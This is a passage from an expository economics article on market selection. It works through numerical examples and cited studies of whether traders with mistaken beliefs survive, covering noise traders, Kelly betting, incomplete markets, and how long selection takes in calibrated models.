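Suppose there are many people like Liam and equally many like Kate, each betting on their own coin. If the groups are infinitely large, the average wealth in each equals its expected value. The wealth of Liam's group then grows by 10% per toss and that of Kate's by 4%, so Liam's group comes to own nearly everything. But if each group has a fixed, finite number of members, every member of Liam's group eventually falls behind every member of Kate's, and the gap between the logarithms of their wealth grows by an average of 0.054 per toss. The share of total wealth held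 by Liam's group therefore goes to zero.

The answer therefore depends on whether the number of traders or the length of time goes to infinity first. Blume and Easley prove this in a similar model where each trader also chooses how much to save. They argue that the number of traders should stay fixed while time passes, since "infinities do not exist in real economies."

The calculation with infinitely many traders can still be a good approximation for a short time. After 100 tosses, about half of the expected wealth of Liam's group comes from people who have seen at least 82 heads. About two people in a million are that lucky, so a group of several million would probably include some. After 1,000 tosses, the threshold is 818 heads, which fewer than one person in 10⁴⁹ would reach. To keep enough lucky members, the group would have to grow about a thousandfold every 60 tosses or so.

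*The Survival and Consequences of Noise Traders* is a numerical study that also takes the returns on risky assets as given. It found that any individual noise trader would probably go bankrupt but the whole group very rarely would. This is a weak kind of survival, because the group avoids bankruptcy as long as one member has some money left, even if the group's share of total wealth is close to zero.

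Part of the original argument still stands. Noise traders can earn more on average and can distort prices while they have money, and new ones may keep arriving. An overconfident trader can also outgrow one with correct beliefs who is more cautious than a logarithmic investor, if saving doesn't respond to beliefs and the reward for taking risk persists. That reward can come from a generous bookmaker, or from an economy that produces more after heads than after tails, where someone has to bear the risk. We saw Dora drive out a cautious Ann in such an economy when the two saved at the same rate.

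### Rules that compete for the same wealth

In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley studied markets where traders' rules determine the prices. A trader's rule specifies what fraction of wealth to save and how to divide the savings between tickets, given everything that has happened so far. The trader may have derived the rule from beliefs and tastes or chosen it arbitrarily. If one trader's rule always gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other rule in the market, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if no one else were trading.

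For independent tosses, we can compare these growth rates by calculating

ln( fraction saved ) − relative entropy of the division between tickets

This is the survival index from the basic model, with the trader's actions in place of her preferences and beliefs. The best possible rule is to save at least as much as anyone else and to divide the savings according to the true probabilities. A logarithmic investor with correct beliefs does this if she is patient enough. Other traders with correct beliefs may not, and they can lose to traders whose rules make no sense as a plan.

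For example, suppose that the coin is fair, total consumption is fixed, and Ann and Dora save the same fraction. Dora has logarithmic utility and believes the chance of heads is 60%. Ann knows the coin is fair but is bold, with γ = 1/3. If Dora owns nearly everything, heads tickets cost 60 cents and tails tickets cost 40. Ann correctly sees that tails is a bargain, but she bets far too much on it, putting only 30.8% of her savings into heads, and falls behind Dora by 0.060 per toss. If Ann owns nearly everything, each ticket costs 50 cents, she divides her savings equally, and Dora falls behind by 0.020 per toss. Dora tends to gain on Ann when she owns more than about 75% of the wealth, and tends to fall behind when she owns less. A correct trader who starts out poor will therefore probably lose to a mistaken one here, even though total consumption carries no risk.

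Most real assets pay something in many states. Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens, Klaus Schenk-Hoppé and others looked for simple rules for investing in such assets, where a rule is simple if the fraction of wealth it puts in each asset doesn't depend on the asset's current price. They assumed that all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. The rule they found divides wealth in proportion to the assets' expected relative payoffs. An asset's relative payoff in a given state is its share of the total payoff of all assets in that state.

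Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. An umbrella company pays its shareholders a total of 6 in rain and 2 in sun, and an ice-cream company pays its shareholders a total of 2 in rain and 8 in sun. The umbrella company provides 75% of the two companies' combined payout in rain and 20% in sun, an average of 47.5%. An investor following the rule therefore puts 47.5% of their investments into the umbrella company and 52.5% into the ice-cream company. With tickets on heads and tails, the winning ticket provides the entire payout, so the rule simplifies to dividing one's savings according to the true probabilities.

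If nearly everyone follows this rule, the two companies' shares are worth 47.5% and 52.5% of the market. The expected growth in a trader's share of wealth is then zero whatever portfolio they hold, but the share varies more if the portfolio departs from the rule, so it typically shrinks. It shrinks quickly for extreme portfolios and very slowly for sensible ones. If someone puts everything into umbrellas, the logarithm of their share falls by an average of 0.204 per period. If they split their money equally between the companies, it falls by only 0.0004, and they would typically take about 12,000 periods to fall behind by a factor of 100.

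Blume and Easley report two results about this rule. In 2005, Evstigneev and his co-authors showed that a trader who follows it drives out everyone else, provided that no rival ends up holding the same portfolio as the whole market. In 2006, they showed that the rule is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different rule can't establish itself. But following the rule requires knowing the true probabilities, so it doesn't help traders with mistaken beliefs.

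### Cautious bettors who improve the forecast

The noise traders in De Long and colleagues' model survive by taking more risk. Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) found in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that inaccurate traders can also survive by taking less risk, and that their survival can make prices more accurate.

In this market, traders bet with each other on the same kind of event again and again. Nobody consumes anything, so total wealth never changes. Each trader has a fixed belief about how likely the event is and stakes a fraction of wealth that depends only on the current price. In the main example, the event happens 60% of the time, but one trader believes the probability is 30% and the other believes it is 80%. The second trader's belief is more accurate, so if both stake the full Kelly amount, that trader ends up with all the wealth and the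 price settles at 80 cents.

Kets and colleagues simulated this market 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds each. When both traders staked only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived. The trader who put the probability at 30% held about 40% of the wealth on average, the other held about 60%, and the average price was exactly right at 60 cents. When traders staked the full amount that suited their own caution, the less accurate one vanished at γ = 1, but as γ rose to 20 the results came to match those for tiny stakes. When a third trader who put the probability at 50% joined in, all three survived at very small stakes.

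Dindo and Massari later analysed this effect for traders who partly trust the price, which is equivalent to staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. It keeps the less accurate trader in the example from losing all their wealth as long as both traders stake less than about 85% of the Kelly amount. When both stake half the Kelly amount, the price tends to stay around 64 cents.

Kets and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that both traders survive at small stakes. They proved that if all traders err in the same direction, betting less does not save the less accurate ones. For example, if the true chance of an event is 60% and two traders believe it is 70% and 80%, the first ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 70 cents, however small the stakes are.

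Traders who stop betting can't lose their wealth to each other, whatever they believe. Kováč (2005), in *Speculation and Survival in Financial Markets*, studied a market with a single risky asset that pays out only at the end, after a long series of public signals about its likely payoff. Sophisticated traders bet on how the signals will move prices, so those with less accurate beliefs are driven out as the number of signals grows. Naive traders invest as if no more signals will arrive. If their beliefs never change, their preferred portfolios don't either, so they stop trading and all survive.

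### How saving cancels the effect of caution

In the basic theorem, caution affects how fast a trader with inaccurate beliefs loses all their wealth, but not whether they lose it. Caution matters more in models with fixed rules because saving doesn't adjust.

To see what the adjustment does, suppose that Nora and Owen are betting with the bookmaker again, but can now also choose how much to save. Owen expects to win a lot of money from a coin that he thinks lands heads 80% of the time. Since his γ is above 1, this makes him feel rich and spend more today. Under the optimal plan that Blume and Easley derive for fixed odds, he saves about 3.1% less than Nora does each period. The effects on the logarithm of his wealth relative to hers are

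betting: +0.011

saving: −0.032

total: −0.021 per toss

The total is exactly Owen's relative entropy, 0.105, divided by his γ of 5. His larger bets still make his wealth grow faster before spending, but his higher spending now outweighs that advantage. His wealth therefore shrinks toward zero relative to Nora's, even though the bookmaker's odds never change.

When γ is below 1, saving works in the opposite direction. A bold Ann bets too much on tails, but if she could choose her own saving rate, she would also save more than Dora to exploit the bargain, and the extra saving would more than make up for her losses.

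Neither adjustment is possible in the market of Kets and colleagues, because nobody consumes. If their two traders, both with γ = 20, instead each chose consumption and bets together in a complete market with a fixed total, the one who believes 30% would fall behind by 0.0044 per round. The odds would typically reach 1 to 100 after about 1,050 rounds. The price of a ticket on the event would end at 80% of the combined price of the two tickets, although the event's true chance is 60%.

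## Incomplete markets: when some disagreements cannot be bet on

The proof that accurate forecasters win assumes that people can bet on anything they disagree about. Suppose instead that nobody sells tickets on Ann and Dora's coin. The only asset is a bond, which pays one unit next period whichever side comes up. Both women have logarithmic utility, the same discount factor and no income apart from their savings.

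Ann and Dora save the same fraction of their wealth and earn the same return, so the ratio of their wealth never changes. In a complete market, Ann would be 7.7 times as rich as Dora after 100 tosses with 50 heads, but because they cannot bet on the tosses here, they are still equally rich.

In a complete market, each trader buys tickets on state s until

price · u′(consumption today) = β · p(s) · u′(consumption in state s)

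This equation contains only one future state, so dividing Dora's version by Ann's ties their marginal utilities to the probabilities they gave that state. An asset that pays in several states gives a weaker condition:

price · u′(consumption today) = β · Σ p(s) · payoff(s) · u′(consumption in state s)

The two women must now agree on the value of the sum, but they can disagree about every term in it. The outcome also isn't Pareto optimal. Ann would sell Dora a heads ticket for 55 cents, and both would expect to gain, but they can't make that trade in this market.

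Beliefs can still affect wealth through saving, though not in this example. With other preferences or sources of income, a person with a mistaken belief can save more or less than they would with an accurate one.

### An optimist who saves more

Blume and Easley built an example in which a mistake about returns leads to more saving. Ann and Rosa each start with one unit of goods and have no later income. They lend to a third trader, who has income in every later period. Each unit they lend pays back 2 units the next period. Ann knows this, but Rosa is certain it will pay back 3 and never learns otherwise. Both have γ = 1/2 and a discount factor of about 0.354.

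When γ is below 1, people save more if they expect a higher return. Ann saves a quarter of her wealth each period and Rosa saves three-eighths. Both actually earn a return of 2, so each period multiplies Ann's wealth by 0.5 and Rosa's by 0.75. Ann's share of their joint wealth at date t is

1 / ( 1 + 1.5^(t − 1) )

This is half at date 1, about 16% at date 5 and 2.5% at date 10. Ann isn't making a mistake by preferring to consume sooner, because she knows that saving pays less than Rosa thinks.

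Rosa doesn't get rich either, because her wealth shrinks by a quarter each period. The borrower, who is more patient and has correct beliefs, ends up consuming nearly everything. The example therefore shows a mistaken trader outlasting an accurate one, but not taking over the economy.

The result also depends on tastes. If Ann and Rosa face the same returns but share a different γ, Rosa's saving rate divided by Ann's is 1.5^(1/γ − 1). The table compares Rosa with Paul, a pessimist who expects a return of 1.5.

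| γ | Rosa's wealth relative to Ann's, per period | Paul's wealth relative to Ann's, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 50% | falls 25% |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | falls 18% | rises 15% |

In complete markets, γ affects only the speed of selection, but here it determines which kind of mistake helps. Blume and Easley had already concluded in 2006 that tastes can matter for survival when markets are incomplete.

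Ann could exploit Rosa's error if she could bet on the return. But if both women are certain, a market for such bets has no equilibrium, because Rosa would sell any number of tickets that pay if the return is 2, at any positive price. Suppose instead that both think the return could be either 2 or 3, with Ann giving 2 a probability of 90% and Rosa giving it 10%. The return is still always 2. If they can only lend, Rosa still saves more, and her wealth grows by about 38% per period relative to Ann's.

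If traders can also buy a ticket that pays only if the return is 2, the market is complete, because there are two possible returns and two assets. Ann always gives nine times as much probability as Rosa to the return that occurs, so Rosa's marginal utility rises ninefold relative to Ann's each period. With γ = 1/2, Rosa's consumption therefore falls by a factor of 81 relative to Ann's each period. Rosa is as optimistic as before, but she now spends her savings on a bet that she always loses.

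Optimists can also hurt accurate traders by bidding up the price of an asset. Someone who knows the asset's true payoff may then see little reason to save, and so consume more today. Blume and Easley point out that this choice is optimal for the accurate trader, even though that trader doesn't survive.

### Losing with correct beliefs

In an incomplete market, a trader can lose everything even if everyone's beliefs are accurate. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) gives an example with one asset and two traders, called Saul and Tess here. Saul receives all of the economy's output as income in the first period, and Tess receives all of it in every later period. Saul buys the asset, a claim to a share of next period's output, from Tess so that he has something to live on. Only Saul has logarithmic utility.

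Suppose output is 12 or 10 with equal probability, and both traders know this. Tess has γ = 3, and both discount factors are 0.95. Saul saves 95% of his wealth every period. Tess cares more than Saul about steady consumption, so she sells him claims when output is low and buys some back when it is high. Once Saul's share of consumption is small, low output multiplies it by 1.18 and high output multiplies it by 0.82.

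These two numbers average to 1, but, as with Dora's bets, one period of each leaves Saul with less than he had, in his case about 3% less. Saul's share typically shrinks at a rate of

ln E( Z^(1 − γ) ) − E( ln Z^(1 − γ) )

where Z is output, E is the average over the possible outputs and γ is Tess's. The rate is above zero whenever output varies and γ isn't 1. Here it is about 1.7% per period, so Saul's share typically falls to a hundredth of its initial level after about 290 periods. He would vanish even if his discount factor were 0.96.

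Adding a bond would make the market complete, and neither trader would vanish, because they are equally patient and equally accurate. Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure of accuracy can determine who survives in incomplete markets. Any sensible measure gives correct beliefs the best possible score, and Saul's beliefs are correct.

They also proved a more general result for two traders and one short-lived asset. If the market stays incomplete in a way that matters to the traders, either one of them vanishes or each trader's consumption comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The theorem covers traders who agree, and traders who disagree as long as the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the history stays within fixed bounds.

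Beker and Chattopadhyay found that income can protect a trader from vanishing. Suppose that incomes depend on which of a finite number of states occurs, that the chance of each state occurring next depends only on the current state, and that debts can't grow without limit. Then in most such economies, a trader whose income never falls below some positive level can't vanish. This holds even if she is impatient or has mistaken beliefs, either of which could ruin her in a complete market. Saul lacks this protection because he earns nothing after the first period.

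However, Beker and Chattopadhyay also found many economies in which a trader with correct beliefs vanishes despite a steady minimum income, though incomes in those economies depend on the whole history. According to Blume and Easley, an earlier draft of Beker and Chattopadhyay's paper used an economy with money and one risky asset, where beliefs also did not determine which trader vanished.

### Why survival doesn't reveal accuracy

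If a trader has survived for centuries in a complete market with equally patient rivals, we can infer that her forecasts were about as good as theirs. Coury and Sciubba (2009) showed in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that this inference fails in incomplete markets, because different beliefs can lead a trader to make exactly the same choices.

For example, suppose that Vera has logarithmic utility and can save or borrow only through a bond. Next period she will consume 1 unit if the harvest is bad, 2 if it is average and 4 if it is good, so her marginal utility will be 1, 0.5 or 0.25. How much she saves today depends on the average of these numbers, weighted by her beliefs.

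| Harvest | Marginal utility | True probability | Vera's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Good | 0.25 | 30% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Vera greatly underestimates the chance of an average harvest, but the weighted average is the same as if she knew the truth. She therefore saves the same amount, pays the same prices and consumes the same in every state. Her error loses her nothing here, whereas in a complete market it would lose her 0.315 per period, and the odds against her would typically reach 1 to 100 in about 15 periods.

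Coury and Sciubba call such beliefs observationally equivalent. They prove that each trader in a complete market has only one belief consistent with a given equilibrium. If markets are incomplete often enough, every survivor's behaviour is also consistent with beliefs that never approach the truth, and two survivors may disagree forever. They state the result for any market with fewer assets than states, but their proof leaves out the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. That requirement adds an equation, so the result generally requires at least two more states than assets. Vera's market meets this condition because it has three states and one bond.

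Vera's error doesn't affect prices, so an economist could argue that it doesn't matter. Coury and Sciubba therefore looked for errors that persist and also affect prices. They started with two identical traders, who have no reason to trade, then made one less patient and less accurate in a way that still gave neither a reason to trade.

Suppose that Ann and Vera both consume 1, 2 or 4 units, as above. Ann knows the true probabilities and has a discount factor of 0.95. Vera is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.90, and overestimates the chance of a bad harvest. If she puts the chances at 34.3%, 40% and 25.7%, her pessimism exactly offsets her impatience, and a bond is worth the same to both of them. If the same is true in every period, they never trade, and both survive. If Vera learned the true probabilities, she would want to borrow, and the bond's price would change. In a complete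 market, her impatience and her inaccurate beliefs would both put her at a disadvantage.

This doesn't contradict Beker and Chattopadhyay's theorem, because the ratio of the probabilities Ann and Vera assign to the history goes to zero or infinity instead of staying within bounds. But both traders survive because each has an income and never trades, so we can infer little from the example about markets where people with opposite views trade heavily.

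### Pessimists who save for bad times

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates how a mistaken trader fares in complete and incomplete markets. Ann and Will have a total income of 1 unit per period. In one state, Ann gets two-thirds and Will gets one-third, and in the other the shares are reversed. Ann knows that the states are equally likely, but Will thinks the state in which he earns less has a probability of 55%. Both have γ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.96. The table shows Will's averages over the simulated histories.

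| Market | Will's consumption at the start | Will's consumption after 100 periods | Will's savings after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets on both states | 0.493 | 0.432 | −1.52 |
| Bond only | 0.492 | 0.526 | +0.88 |

In the complete market, Will buys tickets that pay when his income is low. Some of them are sensible insurance, but he buys too many because he overestimates how often they will pay. After 100 periods, he owes about three times his average income per period. He attributes the debt to bad luck and still expects to end up with nearly everything.

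If only the bond is available, Will prepares for low income by saving. Low income comes less often than he expects, so his savings build up to about 1.8 times his average income. Blume and colleagues take this explanation from Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, who in a 2014 paper describe the pessimist's bonds as a precautionary store of value. By the same reasoning, an optimist would save too little for bad times and fall behind in wealth.

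Rosa's optimism about returns and Will's pessimism about income therefore both help by making them save more. Ann forecasts returns and income more accurately, but she cannot profit from this when she has no way to bet on her forecasts.

Mistaken traders may also survive in a market with every ticket if lenders limit how much people can borrow. In the complete market, Will can borrow up to the full value of his future income, about 12 units, so his consumption can fall towards zero as he pays his debts. If he can never owe more than 1 unit in any state, he can always roll over this debt by paying interest of about 4%, or 0.04 units per period. This leaves him about 0.29 units to consume even when his income is low.

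A collateral requirement has a similar effect if lenders accept assets as security but not future wages. A bad forecaster can lose all his assets but keeps his wages, which he can use to bet again, so his beliefs may keep affecting prices long after he would have vanished from a complete market.

A tax on trading protects a mistaken trader less than a borrowing limit does, because the limit caps how much the trader can lose. Blume and colleagues studied a tax that rises with the square of the amount traded, with the proceeds split equally between the two traders. It slows the mistaken trader's losses but doesn't guarantee survival.

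### Should a market offer every bet?

Economists usually consider it a defect when people can't make bets that all of them want, because the outcome may not be Pareto optimal. Blume and colleagues note that arguments for privatising social security and against regulating finance rely partly on this reasoning. On this view, an outsider is no more justified in overruling Will's forecast than in overruling his taste in food.

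Blume and colleagues reply that beliefs differ from tastes because a person who learns that a belief is false will regret decisions based on it. They illustrate this with a proposal to renovate a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town supports it because they expect crowds of tourists, and the other half because they expect a more pleasant town centre without more visitors. Everybody votes for the work, although half are bound to be disappointed. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

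Dora and Eva's bets on the coin are another case. Suppose each has half a unit to consume whichever side comes up. After trading, Dora, who thinks heads has a 60% chance, consumes 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and Eva, who thinks heads has a 40% chance, does the reverse. Each thinks the bet is worth as much as a 2% rise in consumption, but if the coin is fair, each is about 2% worse off, because the bet adds risk without adding any goods.

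Blume and colleagues prove that when two traders disagree, an outcome that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't also be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. If the traders are equally patient, an outcome that is optimal by the true probabilities never lets anyone's consumption approach zero. So when a complete market ruins its bad forecasters, the outcome is inefficient by the true probabilities.

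But a regulator doesn't know the true probabilities either. Banning Dora and Eva's bet makes both better off only if the true chance of heads is between about 45% and 55%. If it is 60%, Dora was right, and the ban takes away a real gain. Blume and colleagues review several ways economists have proposed to judge a bet without knowing the true probabilities.

Brunnermeier and co-authors compare outcomes under every probability that lies between the traders' own beliefs. In this example, requiring both traders to gain doesn't settle whether the ban is better, because Dora gains from the bet if the chance of heads is 60%. They also compare outcomes by a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. With equal weights, the ban is better whatever the coin's bias, because the bet always lowers the loser's utility by more than it raises the winner's.

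Gilboa and co-authors would count the bet as an improvement only if some single probability made it attractive to everyone taking part. Dora needs a chance above 55% and Eva needs one below 45%, so it fails their test too. If Dora had instead started with 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and Eva with the reverse, the trade that takes them to 0.6 and 0.4 would pass, because at a chance of 50% both would gain from having smaller swings in income.

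Blume and colleagues compare markets over a range of possible beliefs. For their main results, they judge each market by the welfare of its worse-off trader, calculated with the true probabilities. In the simulated economy, they let each trader's belief vary between 45% and 55%. The lowest welfare is equivalent to always consuming 0.468 when traders can buy tickets on both states, and 0.497 when they can trade only the bond. The figure would be 0.5 if both traders knew the truth and could insure each other fully.

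Part of this improvement comes at the accurate trader's expense. When Ann knows the truth and Will believes 55%, the complete market gives her the equivalent of a constant consumption of 0.514 and gives him 0.470. With only the bond, she gets 0.499 and he gets at least 0.497. The restriction therefore lowers Ann's equivalent consumption by about 3% and raises Will's by about 6%. It isn't a Pareto improvement even when welfare is measured with the true probabilities, so the case for it depends on giving enough weight to Will's losses in the complete market.

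The direction of the error also matters. If Will were an optimist who put the chance of his low-income state at 45%, the complete market would leave him only about 3% worse off than the benchmark in which both know the truth, compared with 6% when he is a pessimist. An optimist values his future income more highly, which raises its market price, so he consumes more at the start. Blume and colleagues add that learning would make complete markets more attractive, but people could still lose a lot before their beliefs improved.

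The bond-only market performs well in this example partly because its traders hardly need the missing insurance. Will's spells of low income are short on average, and he can borrow up to 16 times his average income to get through them. If a disability could halve someone's income for life, borrowing would be a poor substitute for insurance, and the harm from banning the ticket that paid out in that event could outweigh the benefit of preventing speculation. Darrell Duffie's 2014 work, which Blume and colleagues cite, considers this trade-off. Limiting speculation can also limit trade that insures people, makes assets easier to sell or brings information into prices.

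## How long selection takes in calibrated models

The theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity. How many years selection takes depends on how much wealth a mistake moves in one year. Economists who calibrate such models usually study investors who are wrong about the average return on shares or the average growth of the economy.

### From an error to a number of years

Suppose Ann and Dora can invest in a share index and a safe asset, and can adjust their holdings at any time. They are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. The index's yearly return follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation, or volatility, σ. Ann knows the average, and Dora overestimates it by e. If the return turns out to be x, the log of the probability Ann gave it exceeds the log of Dora's by

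( (x − μ − e)² − (x − μ)² ) / 2σ² = ( e² − 2e(x − μ) ) / 2σ²

High returns favour Dora and low ones favour Ann. But x equals μ on average, so the term containing x − μ averages to zero, which leaves

rate = ½ · ( e / σ )²

This is Dora's relative entropy per year, and the logarithm of her wealth relative to Ann's falls by this amount in an average year.

A broad share index has a volatility of roughly 16%. If Dora's error is 1 percentage point, the rate is ½ · (1/16)², or about 0.002 a year, and the ratio of her wealth to Ann's takes about 355 years to halve. If her error is 5 points, the rate is about 0.049 a year and the ratio halves in about 14 years. Both times are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published calibration.

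An error five times as large moves wealth 25 times as fast, because the growth Dora loses is proportional to the square of the extra share of her wealth that she puts into the index. This extra share is e/σ², which is 39% for the 1-point error and 195% for the 5-point error.

Over a working life, luck can easily outweigh the smaller error. After 40 years, a 1-point error typically leaves Dora with 92% of Ann's wealth, and she has a 42% chance of being ahead. A 5-point error typically leaves her with 14% of Ann's wealth, and she has a 16% chance of being ahead.

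Dora would also struggle to detect a 1-point error from experience. The average of 100 yearly returns typically differs from the true average by 1.6 points, so a century of data could easily seem to confirm her belief. The ratio of the error to the volatility determines both how fast she loses wealth and how fast evidence against her belief accumulates.

Caution slows selection further, as it did in the coin market. If both women have γ = 5, a 1-point error takes about 1,800 years to halve the ratio of Dora's consumption to Ann's.

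### Slow selection with one risky asset

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies an economy in which some investors know the average growth rate and others are wrong about it. When all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually vanish, as in the basic theorem, but Yan's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, a mistaken investor may come to dominate despite a large, permanent error.

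In the share index example, a small difference in patience can outweigh an error in beliefs. Dora's 1-point error lowers her survival index by 0.002, so if Ann's yearly discount factor is 0.950, Dora needs one of only 0.952 to win in the end.

Results like Yan's depend heavily on the volatility in the calibration. Ivy, the optimist in the section on patience and growth, overestimated the growth of output by half a percentage point when output's volatility was 2%. Relative to volatility, her error is as large as a 4-percentage-point error about the share index. Even so, with her risk aversion of 5 and standard utility, the odds of her consumption would take about 111 years to halve.

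*Equilibrium Portfolio Strategies in the Presence of Sentiment Risk and Excess Volatility* (Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal, 2007) models two groups of investors who have the same preferences and plan their saving and investment optimally. One group believes that a public signal carries news about dividend growth, although it is pure noise. These investors are therefore too optimistic at some times and too pessimistic at others, and share prices swing with their forecasts. The other group interprets the signal correctly.

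Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because the loss depends on the square of the error. An investor who overestimates returns by 5 percentage points half the time and underestimates them by 5 points the other half loses wealth as fast as one who always overestimates them by 5 points. But in the calibration by Dumas and colleagues, overconfident investors who start with half of all consumption still have an expected share of about 20% after 100 years. Stock volatility depends almost linearly on their share of consumption, so roughly two-fifths of the extra volatility they cause at the start would remain.

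As with Liam's wealth, the average share is higher than the typical one. For example, if Dora starts with half the wealth and overestimates the index's return by 5 points, her average share after 100 years is about 9%, but her typical share is below 1%.

The accurate investors in this model bet cautiously against the others. Even when both groups have the same forecast today, the accurate investors hold fewer shares than expected for their wealth because they can't predict how the others' mood will change. Dumas and colleagues found that accurate investors follow almost the same strategy whether the others are slightly or very overconfident.

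### Investors who learn, and die

The mistaken investors in Yan's model and the overconfident investors stay wrong forever. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people adapt their beliefs to what they see, but newcomers with random beliefs keep replacing them, so the population never reaches agreement.

A comment on this model, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), calculates how long disagreements last. In the calibrated economy, people live 50 years on average, and their beliefs reflect roughly their last year of experience. A gap between two people's beliefs shrinks to about 0.6% of its initial size in five years. The standard deviation of beliefs is 0.29 at birth, 0.04 among people aged one to five, and 0.0004 among those aged five to twenty.

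Once two people agree, they have nothing to bet on, so their relative wealth stays constant. Nearly all wealth differences in this economy therefore arise in the first few years of life. Learning prevents further losses but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Selection starts again with each new arrival, because each brings a new random belief.

### Why the number of bets matters

Selection is much faster in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, a 2013 paper by Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges the expected returns of many assets by 20% loses almost 95% of his consumption and wealth in about 25 years. They estimate the welfare cost at about 40% of the economy's total wealth, and contrast these results with the modest losses found in earlier studies of single-asset economies.

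The formula suggests why having many assets makes such a difference. If an asset's expected return is 10%, a 20% error in estimating it is 2 percentage points. With a volatility of 16%, this error lowers the log odds by about 0.008 a year, so the odds would take 89 years to halve. But if Dora makes similar errors about several assets with independent returns, the losses add up. Between 15 and 20 independent errors of this size would cause her to lose 95% of her wealth in 25 years.

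Dora loses at the same yearly rate however often she trades the same index. Suppose she and Ann divide the year into 250 trading days. The average daily return and Dora's error about it are each 1/250 of their yearly values. Daily volatility falls only to 1/√250 of the yearly figure, so her daily rate of loss is 1/250 of the yearly rate, which adds up to the same loss over the year. Selection speeds up only if each new bet is on something else she misjudges.

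Suppose instead that Dora forecasts a thousand separate events a year, each with a true chance of 50%, and Ann knows the true chances. They bet on one event after another. The table compares these bets with a single year-round bet on the index, assuming logarithmic utility.

| What they bet on | Dora's error | Odds halve in | Odds go from even to 1 to 100 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 1 point | 355 years | 2,358 years |
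| Share index | 5 points | 14 years | 94 years |
| 1,000 events a year | 1 point | 3.5 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 events a year | 5 points | 50 days | 11 months |

With a 1-point error, selection is about a hundred times as fast when Dora bets on the thousand events. Her errors can be in different directions, but the outcomes must be independent, since a thousand tickets on one election would amount to a single bet.

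Selection is also faster when traders can bet directly on what they disagree about. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of approval and Dora thinks it has a 60% chance. If she can buy a ticket that pays on approval, she loses 0.0204, as she did on each toss of the coin. Now suppose she and Ann can trade only the company's shares, which rise by 10% on approval and fall by 10% on rejection. Dora overestimates their expected return by 2 points. Other news also moves the shares, with a volatility of 30%, which brings their total volatility to about 32%. Dora now loses only about 0.002, because the unrelated noise makes Ann bet less on her better forecast, and selection is about ten times slower.

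### Does slow selection matter?

On one view, these estimates make the hypothesis nearly useless for explaining today's share prices. Investors whose forecasts for the index are off by a percentage point can keep most of their wealth for their whole lives, and new investors bring new errors before selection has removed the old ones. *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?*, a 2005 draft by Dumas and colleagues, concludes that accurate investors can do little to exploit excess volatility, and so eliminate it, "except in the very long run".

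This argument is strongest for broad questions such as the average return on shares, where each year provides little evidence. It is much weaker where people settle many separate bets or where errors are large. Someone who bets on a thousand bad forecasts a year can lose nearly everything in a year or two, so people who still have a lot of money to bet in such a market are unlikely to be making large errors.

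Smaller errors can distort returns less at first but more in total, which weakens a possible defense of the hypothesis, that small errors last longest because they matter least. In the model of Dumas and colleagues, accurate investors require an extra return because others disagree with them. This extra return is proportional to the size of the disagreement times the other group's share of consumption, so halving the error halves the distortion at first. But investors with the smaller error take four times as long to lose a given share of their wealth, so the total distortion over time is about twice as large.

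Small errors can also greatly change the price of a long-lived asset. Suppose a company's dividends grow by 3% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%. The company is a small part of an economy in which total consumption is fixed, and Ann and Dora discount the future at 7% a year. Ann knows the true growth rate, so she values the company at 1/(0.07 − 0.03), or 25 times its yearly dividend. If Dora expects growth of 4%, she values it at 1/(0.07 − 0.04), or 33 times. With logarithmic utility and a complete market, the price is the average of their valuations weighted by wealth. The table shows how far the price typically exceeds Ann's valuation if the two start equally rich.

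| Dora's error about growth | At the start | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 point | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 2 points | 50% | 31% | 9% |
| 3 points | 150% | 44% | 1.5% |

Smaller errors distort the price less at the start, as the defender says. Selection barely reduces an error of 0.2 points over 300 years, but an error that small never matters much. After 300 years, though, the 1-point error distorts the price more than any other error in the table, and overpricing a company by 12% is a noticeable mistake. If a pessimist who expects growth of 2% replaced Ann, the errors would partly cancel, but the price would still start about 7% too high.

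The defence works better for assets that pay out soon. If Dora expects growth of 4% instead of 3%, she overvalues next year's dividend by about 1%. When she owns half of the wealth, a claim to that dividend alone therefore costs about 0.5% too much. The price of the whole company is much further off because her error grows with each later dividend.

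## What laboratory markets and trading records show

The calibrated models assume that mistaken investors plan their saving as carefully as accurate ones do. Real people may not, and a mistaken trader who saves enough can outlast an accurate one, as Rosa did when she overestimated the return on her loans. Economists have to observe people to find out whether those with wrong beliefs tend to save more or less than those with right ones.

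### Beliefs and saving in the laboratory

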